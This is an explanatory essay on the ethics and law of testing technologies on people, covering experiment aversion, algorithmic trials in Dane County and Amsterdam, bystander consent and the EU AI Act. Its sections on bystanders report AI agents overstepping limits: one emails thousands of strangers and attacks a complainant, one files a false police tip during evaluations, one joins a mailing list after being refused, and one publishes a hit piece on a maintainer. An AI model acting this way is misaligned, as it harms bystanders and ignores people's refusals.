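On this view, disapproval of the test can leave employees worse off. Some managers refuse to tell staff about a test even afterwards because they fear outrage, and a university ethics board may then reject it. Without the test, the executive picks a letter by intuition and sends it to everyone. If she picks the worse letter, employees save less than they might have, and nobody finds out. Meyer defended Facebook's emotion experiment on similar grounds, because outside studies disagreed about whether cheerful or gloomy posts harmed users more, and only Facebook could settle the question.

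Her claim covers only low-risk tests on people who stand to benefit from the answer, where asking for consent would make the results useless. She also wants independent reviewers to examine such tests beforehand and subjects to be told about them afterwards. For riskier products she favours trials in small groups before release, as with new drugs, although some people must still be exposed first. Some practices should be forbidden rather than tested, and tuning Facebook's feed to swing an election would be one of them.

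### Do people dislike experiments, or what is in them?

To measure the reaction, Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, most of them Americans recruited online. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. On average, participants rated printing the precautions on every doctor's badge 3.93 and putting posters in every treatment room 4.35. When the director assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, the average was 2.74.

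The researchers found smaller effects in scenarios about genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans and three other subjects, but none in a scenario about a basic income. Health care providers reacted much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers classified people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy. None of these scenarios mentioned consent.

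Dislike of randomness explains only part of this. In another scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and each doctor always prescribed the same blood pressure drug, so chance already decided who got what. Participants still rated a formal test lower, but the gap was about 30% smaller than before. When the researchers repeated the study with people recruited through a mobile phone survey company, the gap shrank enough that it could have been due to chance.

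Rob Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn came to the opposite conclusion after six studies of corporate experiments. In *Critical Condition*, they report that people who accepted every policy in an experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When people found one of the policies unacceptable, they disliked the experiment too, but less than they disliked that policy.

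Part of the dispute is about which ratings to compare. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, imagine giving people a dessert that contains either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot digest lactose and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but a random draw between them is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments. They argue that the experiment should be compared with whichever option each person likes less. Meyer's team could not make this comparison because each participant had rated only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues approximated it by pairing ratings from different people, and used a new sample of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's ratings of two policies agree. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the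 aversion disappeared.

They left out the hospital and drug scenarios, where they thought the test version described a different situation. Only the test version makes the hospital director appear to withhold a life-saving reminder for no reason and the doctor seem unsure how to treat patients.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, a team that included Meyer, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test side by side:

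| Scenario | Policy each person liked less (average rating) | Experiment (average rating) | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety precautions | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

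Participants rated the experiment lower than the less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, which is the comparison Dietvorst's team had asked for. The result was reversed for self-driving cars, and Heck and colleagues could not explain why. Participants also disagreed more than one would guess from the averages. About a quarter objected to the test while accepting both policies, but more than a third thought the test was the best of the three options.

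The two teams still disagree about what an experiment reveals. Anyone who hears about a test learns that there was another option and that the person in charge does not know which is better. Dietvorst's team considers this a flaw in the scenarios, while Meyer's team considers it realistic because people seldom hear about the options an organisation rejected. In the comments that Meyer's team classified, nearly a tenth of participants assumed that experts already knew, or ought to know, what works. A test undermines that trust, but the trust was often misplaced. A director who puts the precautions on every badge without evidence is just as uncertain and less open about it.

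### Two tests by public agencies

There may still be good reasons to judge tests more harshly. The blogger jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, defends a broad opposing principle that an organisation that may do A and may do B may also run an experiment to compare them, unless the experiment would hurt people or break a duty to them. On this view, the treatment in the notorious cases was wrong in itself, since nobody should leave syphilis untreated, with or without a comparison group. The principle could fail if a test treats people unequally, uses some of them for the sake of others, takes place in secret or exposes people to a system that nobody would otherwise have launched. Two public agencies ran tests that bear on all of these objections.

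Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. The scores come with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for all eligible cases but printed them for the hearing only if the case number ended in an even digit. The court commissioner, who decided on release, could ignore the scores and the recommendation.

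*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Commissioners released people on a signature in 705 of 948 cases with the scores and 705 of 943 without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their decisions were no more accurate. Using the formula alone would have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have reoffended.

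The full results appeared in January 2024 in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues). Showing commissioners the scores clearly affected some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the commissioner saw the scores, compared with 58% when they did not. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of cases with the scores and 27% without, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the formula was poor at separating high risks from low ones, and that bail deterred only about one defendant in twenty.

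Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model trained on past records to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation for possible fraud. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam wrote that the model used 15 data points, chose applications better than staff did, and treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then piloted it on live applications. According to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city had revised the model after earlier tests revealed bias, but some bias remained in the pilot, including against women. MIT Technology Review (2025) reported that the city had found the system neither fair nor effective. The city dropped the project.

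### Where the objections hold

In Dane County, two people with the same record could be treated differently because one case number ended in 4 and the other in 5. In her chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy* (2018), Michelle Meyer argues that random assignment is normally fair under equipoise, when there is no good evidence that either option is better, as was the case in Dane County. Her argument is stronger for retirement letters than for courts, whose authority depends on treating like cases alike. But the hearings had never been uniform. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found in early data from the trial that bail varied less when commissioners saw the scores than when they did not. High-scoring defendants also had reason to prefer the trial, because all of them would have faced the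 stricter treatment if commissioners had received the scores in every case. In Amsterdam the unfairness came from the model, and a full launch would have extended its bias to every woman who applied.

Meyer's defence of testing also requires that the people who bear the risk belong to the group that benefits. Her own chapter describes a test that fails this condition. A casino company put two sets of slot machines on its floor, one that kept 5% of the money players staked and one that kept 7%. Players used both equally often and lost more on the second, so the company set all its machines to 7%. Meyer points out that if a 7% share is ethical, an experiment showing that players will put up with it does not make it unethical. But the company used the players' behaviour as evidence for taking more of their money, and without the test it might have been too cautious to try.

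The county and the city were at least trying to serve the people they tested, but a person arrested in 2018 gained little from results that arrived in 2024, unless they were arrested again. The results were more useful to the dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, that had already adopted the formula. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a later trial in Utah to improve the same formula. Defendants and welfare applicants cannot go elsewhere, as a casino's customers can. This makes it harder to justify testing a system on them, but also harder to justify imposing an untested one.

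Neither test was secret. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), the county official who managed policy innovation, wrote in the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that defendants learned of the study while in custody. Harvard University's review board had approved the study. The memo mentions no way to refuse, and people in jail are badly placed to object. However, according to Meyer's chapter, taking away a choice wrongs people only if they have a right to that choice outside the experiment, and defendants do not normally choose what a commissioner reads.

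Being open about the scores complicated the analysis a little. The main commissioner usually mentioned them when he announced a decision, and an official in the courtroom reminded him if he forgot. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to assume that the scores affected defendants' behaviour only through the commissioner's decision, which would be false if hearing about a high score changed what a defendant did next. Comparing crime rates in the two groups doesn't require this assumption.

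Amsterdam described its pilot in a public register and, after a public records request, released versions of the model and data on its results. Places that had put fraud models into use were less careful. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*) that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

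### Would the launch have happened anyway?

Meyer's argument compares a test with an untested launch, but an organisation might otherwise have done nothing. Suppose it serves n people, would launch for all of them without a test with probability q, and gives the new system to a share f of them during a test. While the test lasts, f × n people are exposed to the system, compared with an average of q × n if there is no test. The test therefore exposes fewer people only if

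f < q.

A test on half the population reduces expected exposure only if the chance of an untested launch was above 50%. For a test on 1% of people, the threshold is 1%. This comparison leaves out the later benefit that the results can protect everyone if the organisation acts on them.

In Dane County, a launch was almost certain. The county had begun giving commissioners the scores about a month before random assignment started, so the trial took the scores away in half the cases. The trial also produced evidence that the people involved could not have supplied. Jason Hanson, the commissioner who held most of the hearings, believed the scores improved his decisions and told the researchers, "It's the best tool I have." Without a comparison group, the county would have had little reason to doubt him.

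For Amsterdam the answer is less clear. The city said it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better, which suggests it might have kept its existing process. In that case, the pilot exposed applicants to a risk they would not otherwise have faced. The city's best defence is that staff also had biases, and that its analysis had found the model fairer on almost every measure. The pilot then revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed. A silent trial could have shown which groups the model flagged most often without sending anyone for investigation. But it could not have shown whether the additional applications the model flagged deserved investigation, because nobody would have investigated them.

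Running an experiment does not ensure that officials will act on its results. Amsterdam waited for its results and gave up the model. Dane County stopped random assignment at the end of 2019 and, from 3 January 2020, gave commissioners the scores for every eligible defendant in custody, four years before the final results. The interim report, published in August 2020, warned that it was too early to say whether the scores did good or harm. Defendants in those years were no longer part of an experiment, but commissioners were receiving scores from a formula that nobody had yet shown to work there.

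## What is owed to bystanders who cannot refuse?

Elaine Herzberg had no dealings with Uber before March 2018, when one of the company's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed her as she crossed a four-lane road near Tempe, Arizona. Defendants in Dane County, by contrast, learned that a study was under way, and Amsterdam's welfare applicants had at least asked the city for something. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, recounts that the software failed to detect the collision in advance, that a smartphone had distracted the person monitoring the car, and that neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the tests. Uber could not have asked Herzberg, a bystander, for her consent because nobody knew in advance who would cross that road.

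### Tests that people cannot avoid

Mollen calls the underlying problem coupling, an idea he developed with Michael Klenk. A test couples two options when it stops people from choosing one without the other. Researchers in Eindhoven tested lighting panels meant to reduce aggression, first in a laboratory and then for two years on a busy nightlife street. People could refuse the laboratory test and still go out for the evening, but they could avoid the street test only by staying away from the street.

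Telling people about a test does not undo the coupling, because they still cannot use the street without taking part. Mollen and Klenk think how serious this is depends on how much people need what they would have to give up, how dangerous the test is, and how much control they have over it. A customer who dislikes a supermarket's trial of software that detects shoplifting can usually shop elsewhere, but someone who lives on the street under test cannot easily avoid it.

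One objection is that ordinary life is full of coupled options, such as a toll road that nobody can use without paying. Mollen and Klenk reply that drivers know about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road doesn't take away a free option people already had. They accept that converting a free road into a toll road raises questions similar to those about tests. Launching a finished product does too. A driverless taxi service ends the option of walking through a city without driverless cars, whether or not the company is still testing them. Coupling therefore gives bystanders a complaint against untested launches as well as experiments.

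The right to withdraw fails for a related reason. Codes of research ethics let subjects leave a study without penalty. Mollen (2023), in *Moving out of the Human Vivarium*, argues that leaving carries a penalty if it makes people worse off than before they joined, even if nobody intends to punish them. His example is the experimental home, where people live while researchers test heating, sensors and other technology on them. If researchers install a device in a participant's own house and she changes her mind, they can remove it. If she has moved into their house, she has to move out, and moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020. Mollen concludes that researchers should cancel out such costs or study only temporary residents who have a home to return to.

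A pedestrian who wants to avoid test cars is in much the same position as Petra, except that Petra agreed to move in. The pedestrian can withdraw only by giving up streets that she used freely before.

### When the tester doesn't know who is affected

Researchers also have duties that they can carry out only if they know whom their test affects. Earlier writers had noticed this difficulty with consent, and Mollen argues that it extends to compensating people for harm, telling them about the test afterwards, protecting vulnerable people and adding up the risks. He calls it the identification problem. It can be conceptual, when people disagree about who counts as affected, or practical, as it was for Uber.

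France's nuclear testing in the Algerian Sahara, which began in 1960, is an extreme case. Fallout spread over neighbouring countries, and nomads turned contaminated scrap metal into jewellery and kitchen utensils, which carried radiation far beyond the test sites. By the time France acknowledged responsibility and offered compensation in 2010, many victims had died and others were hard to trace.

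How far the problem excuses a tester depends on the setting. Mollen compares tests in four settings, and an AI agent that writes to strangers makes a useful fifth:

| Test | Can the tester tell whom it affects? | What the tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's altered feeds | Yes, account by account | Ask users, or tell them afterwards |
| Amazon's trial of a robot in its warehouses | Yes, staff with access to the building | Ask staff, and offer other work to those who refuse |
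| Dutch police sensors on a nightlife street | Hardly | Put up signs and consult residents |
| Dutch police trial of body cameras | Only as officers meet people | Tell people on the spot |
| Emails from an AI agent | Yes, address by address | Say who is responsible, and stop when someone objects |

From June to September 2026 an AI agent called ColonistOne sent 2,150 emails to journalists and academics, asking whether it had discovered something new in their field. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* reports that about 60 researchers replied, and that some told it not to write again. The agent's operator, a software developer in England, had chosen not to restrict its emails because he wanted to give it "creative autonomy". When a professor complained to the operator, the agent emailed the professor to criticise the complaint.

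Nobody can refuse an email before it arrives, but an agent's operator can make sure that people who object don't get another, and can answer complaints personally. Mollen thinks failing to identify people is worse when testers could have done so. By that standard, ColonistOne's operator has a weaker excuse than Uber had, although Uber's test was far more dangerous.

### May anyone impose a risk without asking?

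People expose one another to danger all the time by driving, cooking with gas in blocks of flats and going to work with a cold. Ordinary life would stop if every such risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it. But if consent were never needed, a company could endanger anyone whenever it expected the total benefit to be large enough.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this problem for his own theory of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether, if breaking someone's arm violates their rights, imposing a one in a million risk of breaking it does too, and he could find no natural place to draw the line. In *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent comes from medicine, where a patient decides about their own body and can veto what the doctor proposes. Giving a veto to everyone near a new road or factory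 would block almost every project, and it is often impossible to establish who should have one.

One possible answer is compensation. Nozick considered letting people cross others' boundaries without permission if they paid in full for the harm. He recognized that prior agreement may be impossible, for example when someone is certain to be harmed but nobody knows who. But he also argued that a general policy of allowing harm in return for payment would frighten people, including those who were never harmed. A promise to compensate injured pedestrians does little for someone who is now afraid to cross the road, and it cannot compensate Herzberg, who was killed.

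Another approach weighs risks against benefits, and the result depends on whose benefits count. According to Mollen, Hansson distinguishes a collectivist principle, which compares everyone's total risk with everyone's total benefit, from an individual one, which requires that each person's risk be outweighed by benefits to that same person. Suppose that a test of driverless taxis is worth $100 to each of 1,000 riders and exposes 10,000 pedestrians to a risk that each would pay $5 to avoid. The riders gain

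1,000 × $100 = $100,000,

and the pedestrians lose

10,000 × $5 = $50,000.

The test satisfies the collectivist principle but not the individual one, because the pedestrians get nothing. If the riders paid each pedestrian $6, each rider would still keep $40 and each pedestrian would be $1 better off. This would satisfy both principles, but the company would have to find the pedestrians. A city could come close to the same result by taxing the rides and spending the money on safer crossings.

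People tolerate ordinary traffic partly because the risk is reciprocal: each driver endangers the others and gains the freedom to drive. Hansson develops this idea in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right may give way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. The principle applies to the system as a whole, so a pedestrian need not benefit from each car that passes. It is harder to satisfy when a company runs a test, because the pedestrian imposes no comparable risk on the company. The company can still satisfy it by making the streets safer for her or by sharing the gains in some other way.

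Even a test that benefits bystanders may leave them with no say. Mollen cites Maheshwari and Nyholm, who object to "dominating" risks, which one party can impose on others who cannot check its power. They have in mind residents of neighbourhoods where companies test self-driving cars. On this view, a company that could put test cars on a street whenever it liked would wrong the residents even if the cars never hit anyone. Compensation does not answer this complaint, but a public authority with the power to stop the test would partly answer it.

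### A community's approval in place of individual consent

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, built such public control into a general proposal. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) treats introducing a new technology into society as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits easily. He argues that predictions cannot make up for this inexperience, because many effects appear only in use, and that society should therefore introduce such technologies under conditions that make the experiment acceptable.

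Van de Poel groups 16 conditions under the principles of avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. Since individual consent is often impracticable, he replaces it with other protections. The people affected must be informed about the experiment, able to influence how it is set up, run, monitored and stopped, and able to withdraw. A body with democratic legitimacy must also approve the experiment.

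Other conditions limit the damage while people are still learning. Developers should experiment only if they have no other reasonable way to find out what they need to know. They should contain the risks as far as they can, watch for harm, start small and expand deliberately, and be willing and able to change course or stop. They must distribute risks and benefits fairly and give vulnerable people extra protection. Harm should be reversible, or those responsible should compensate for it.

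Critics have attacked both the idea of a social experiment and van de Poel's conditions. In 2013 Martin Peterson, replying to an earlier version of the proposal, argued against treating new technologies as social experiments at all. Hansson has noted that an experiment normally involves planned interventions and observations, but that some academics use the word for activities whose main feature is that nobody plans or monitors them properly. Van de Poel's conditions require planning and monitoring, so Hansson's objection applies more to the label than to the conditions.

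Mollen's identification problem is more damaging. Several of the conditions, including withdrawal, compensation and protection for the vulnerable, require testers to know who is in the experiment. If the affected people are unknown, it is also unclear which body may approve the test for them. Mollen reports a similar dispute over trials of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. Researchers agree that they should involve "the community" but disagree about who belongs to it. However it is defined, a majority of its members may approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority.

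Mollen also doubts that people can always correct an experiment once it has begun. Van de Poel argues that in a small, closely monitored test, harm stays limited and developers can act on problems early. But a school or hospital that tries out a language model usually cannot change the model when something goes wrong. It can only decide how to use the model or stop using it.

The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi object to giving up on consent so readily. In a passage that Mollen quotes, they write that "if one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions", and point to the phone alerts and broadcasts that governments already use for road closures and missing children. This is a good argument against secrecy, but it does less to show that bystanders can consent, because someone who gets an alert about test cars on her street still can't keep them off it.

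### Driverless cars on public roads

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the strongest case that a test can benefit the bystanders it uses. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At that rate, 100 miles in a Waymo lead to as many injury crashes as 18 miles of human driving. The service therefore reduces the total number of injury crashes as long as every 100 miles it drives replace more than 18 miles of human driving, and trips that riders would otherwise have taken by train replace none.

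If most rides replace car trips, even a pedestrian who never uses the service gains from it, and the service passes both of Hansson's tests for weighing risk. But deaths are much rarer than injuries. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at the national rate human drivers would have had about three over the same distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. An average over all roads is also a poor guide to unusual situations.

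Unusual situations got Waymo into trouble that autumn. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By 30 November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

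The safety record and the freeway ban are compatible. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have little experience with it, so the same car may be experimental on one kind of road and not on another. After 270 million miles, Waymo's ordinary city driving is hard to call experimental, but its driving at closed freeways still is. The construction workers and officers standing there are the bystanders with the most to lose. The relevant figure for them is how often the cars mishandle a closure, which an overall crash rate does not measure.

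The episode also illustrates several of van de Poel's conditions. A public authority could stop part of the service without stopping all of it, and it did so before anyone was injured. Because of the ban, some riders will make the same journey with a human driver, who may be more dangerous. Still, an authority that waited for an injury before acting would be using the workers to find out how serious the fault was.

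A good safety record cannot settle whether the early tests were justified, because it did not exist at the time. People who walked past the first driverless cars faced a risk of unknown size, and their protection depended on human monitors, slow expansion and honest reporting. Uber's test in Arizona lacked a proper monitor and public notice. Unlike bystanders to Waymo's later service, the people it endangered could do nothing to stop it.

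Compensating bystanders after a road crash is easier than Mollen's general argument suggests. Uber could not identify Herzberg before the crash, but her identity was known afterwards. The identification problem is hardest where harm is delayed or spread thinly, as with radiation or a loss of trust, and much easier where a car hits someone and the car has an owner.

### A false tip to the police

A test can also reach outsiders by accident. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some run by American government agencies. In July, one model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

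The tip ended up labelled as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Their objection was reasonable, because until Anthropic noticed and disclosed the false tip, the police had only their own filters to protect them from it. If an investigator had believed it, it could have taken detectives' time away from real leads, hurt a victim's family, or put an innocent person under suspicion. A company that judges the impact afterwards, knowing that none of this happened, leaves out the risk that it could have.

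The police differ from Herzberg in that Anthropic did not have to guess whom the test had affected, because the model had written to a particular organisation through the organisation's own website. Once the company had found the message, it had no reason to delay on account of the identification problem. Finding it sooner would have required closer monitoring, which is one of van de Poel's conditions.

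The police also get no obvious benefit that would justify their part in the test. Everyone gains a little if developers discover faults before they release a model, and Mollen argues that some faults appear only under real conditions. An evaluation confined to copies of websites may miss these faults, which would then affect outsiders on a larger scale after release. But that argument doesn't require developers to use sites whose owners know nothing about the test. A developer could arrange evaluations with organisations that agree to receive artificial messages and know how to recognise them. This would undo the coupling between the test and the public service. Anthropic responded to its findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders but makes the tests less realistic.

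### Is posting in public a form of consent?

On 15 October 2026, an AI agent named Velvet Vale introduced itself to the more than 7,500 subscribers to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR), an academic society, according to Infobae's *Un agente de IA entró sin permiso a un foro de expertos* (2026). It told them that it was not a person and had been reading their messages for weeks, and asked whether an AI collaborator could belong to an intellectual community without pretending to be human.

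Dozens of researchers replied that they did not consent to their messages being used as training data. Some left the list, and others demanded that the agent get approval from an ethics committee. The administrators expelled the agent about an hour after its introduction. They explained that it had asked to join months earlier and had subscribed anyway after they refused. Members wondered whether it was a covert experiment, but a private individual had set it up. Heute, an Austrian newspaper, reports that he had created it to keep him company and had noticed little of what it was emailing.

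The list's public archive, which has existed since at least 2001, complicated the researchers' protests. Sarah Roberts, the association's president, reminded members of the archive and wrote that her own messages were surely in training datasets already, mostly without her consent. Heute went further and reported that members had agreed to the use of their posts for any purpose by joining the list.

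The association's rules do not support that claim. Subscribers agree to follow AoIR's *Mailing List Rules and Etiquette*, which requires civility and real names and limits advertising. The association also warns them that posts go into a public archive, that others can easily copy and circulate messages beyond their intended audience, and that it accepts no responsibility if this happens. Warning subscribers that others may copy their messages does not give anyone permission to do so. Nor could subscribers in 2001 have understood what training a language model on their messages would involve, so even a clause explicitly allowing it would not have met the National Commission's standard for valid consent.

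The members wrote in a public archive, so they could hardly demand a veto over who read it, and there is no evidence that the agent's operator trained a model on their messages. Their stronger complaint was that the association, which reserves the right to refuse subscriptions, had refused the agent's, and the agent ignored that decision. A group's permission cannot replace its members' consent to serious risks, but it is a sensible way to decide who may join a conversation, and asking the administrators takes one email. The association had planned a roundtable on the history of its research ethics for 21 August (AoIR's *Time correction* (2026)), less than two months before the agent introduced itself. It has since banned AI agents from the list.

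Open membership rules don't protect people whom an agent singles out. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used plotting software matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent searched the internet for information about him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. At first nobody knew whose agent it was, so he had no one to ask for a correction. After the operator came forward, Shambaugh quoted a commenter who had looked at the agent's instructions and observed that it had caused real harm even though nobody had told it to be malicious.

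An operator's good intentions therefore do little to protect bystanders, who need to know which person is responsible for an agent before anything goes wrong. In April 2026 a group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, was discussing its existing rule against bots on its mailing list. Quin (2026) suggested telling bots on the sign-up page that any human who had sent them must be a participating member, and that bots with no human behind them could neither read nor post. This rule would give the other members a person to complain about and, if necessary, remove. But it relies on operators to obey it, and Velvet Vale had joined AoIR's list after the association turned it away.

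## Which laws protect people in AI tests?

In the United States, legal protection depends mostly on who pays for a test and what kind of product it involves. The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts or supports. The FDA's rules on consent and review cover trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, even if a private company pays for them. A start-up that uses investors' money to test an unapproved AI eye exam on patients therefore has to follow research rules, but one that tests a chatbot, a price or a hiring program usually does not. These rules did not cover Facebook's emotion experiment or OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering model.

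Consumer protection law covers part of what is left. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The measured effect of Facebook's test was tiny, so unfairness would have been hard to prove. Deception was a more promising charge because Facebook's terms did not yet mention research, and EPIC complained to the agency in 2014. But a company can avoid that charge by mentioning research in its terms, as Facebook later did.

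Some states go further. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds the work, and in 2014 two law professors argued that Facebook had broken this law. But a company that compares two versions only to choose one for its own product can still argue that it is not doing research. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their most advanced models, as *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out. This may help prevent disasters, but it does not give people a right to refuse a test.

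### Where the European rules begin

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a consent rule that binds private companies. The Act regulates AI as a product, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, welfare decisions and policing, and safety components of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

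Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system is put on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, which means temporarily testing the system on real people or in real settings during that period. A company can therefore run a hiring program on old applications without following the Act, but the Act applies if the program chooses which real applicants to interview. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) adds that calling a product a "beta" does not exempt it, because a system can be on the market even if it is free.

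A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A commercial chatbot does not qualify just because a scientist uses it in a study.

The boundary is less clear in hospitals. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a summary for health managers, suggests that purely technical checks, unrelated to a system's clinical purpose, may still count as development. It also lists ways a developer might try to stay exempt, such as adding live data to a simulation or collecting data silently on site. A silent trial could fall on either side, since it changes nobody's care but tests the software's clinical predictions on current patients.

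### Eleven conditions for a real-world test

Article 60 governs real-world tests of high-risk systems. A company that wants to try the exploring hiring program on live applications must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules that out, according to the text in *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, an online guide from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

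Presumed approval prevents a slow regulator from blocking useful tests, but it may also let a dangerous test go ahead because an overworked regulator has not read the application. Under a similar rule in American drug law, a company may start a trial 30 days after filing its application if the FDA has not objected, but a review board must also approve the trial. Article 60 leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require but adds none, and in most countries no one requires an ethics board to review a test of hiring software.

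The company must also register the test in an EU database and have an office or legal representative in the EU. It may run the test only for as long as necessary, up to six months, and can extend it once by up to another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why. This limit rules out indefinite exploration that disadvantages users. It may also be too short to reveal slow harms or show whether the people the program selected became good employees.

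The company must also protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and qualified staff with real authority must oversee the system. The company must have a written agreement with any employer that takes part, and it may send data outside the EU only under legal safeguards. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. An employer can easily reverse a rejection while the job is open, but doing so is much harder after hiring someone else.

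The regulator may inspect the test without warning. The company must report any serious incident. It must also reduce the danger at once or, failing that, suspend or end the test. It is liable under existing EU and national law for any damage. Article 60 does not make a claim easier to prove, so a job applicant who was turned down would still have to show that they lost the job because the program wrongly rejected them.

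The remaining condition is consent, on which Article 60 is stricter than the American rules. It does not waive consent for tests that pose minimal risk or for tests in which asking everyone would be impracticable. A trial like the Korean one, which switched whole hospitals to a cardiac-arrest alarm without asking patients, would not meet its conditions.

This strictness defeats the purpose of some tests. If Amsterdam ran its welfare fraud pilot under Article 60, it would have to ask every applicant for permission. Applicants with something to hide would presumably refuse, and the city would learn little about how well the model finds fraud. If the city went straight to full use, it would not need anyone's consent.

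Launching an AI system is also easier than testing one because most companies need no authorisation to put a system on the market and assess for themselves whether it complies, as Genicot and Moraes (2025) explain in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act*. The Act therefore requires a regulator's approval for a small test but usually not for a launch to everyone, which is close to the double standard that Michelle Meyer criticised. The justification is that a system on the market must meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight, which a prototype may not yet meet. This justification is weak for now because the EU has postponed those requirements.

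Article 60 leaves a larger gap for adaptive systems, because it covers tests before a system reaches the market and adaptive systems do most of their learning afterwards. Once a high-risk system is on sale, its maker can compare two versions on users, and Article 60 gives them no right to refuse. The article does not cover ordinary chatbots and news feeds at all unless they have a high-risk use.

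### What people must be told

Article 61 sets out how to obtain consent. The provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a system, must ask people before they take part, and their agreement must be free. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, the provider must explain, in clear and concise terms:

- what the test is for, and any inconvenience it may cause;
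- how it will run and how long the person will be in it;
- the right to refuse or withdraw, at any time and without giving a reason;
- how to ask for one of the system's decisions to be reversed or ignored;
- the test's registration number, and whom to contact.

The consent must be dated and documented, and each person must get a copy. People who withdraw can have their personal data deleted immediately and permanently, and must not be disadvantaged for withdrawing. An employer would therefore need an ordinary selection process for applicants who refuse the program.

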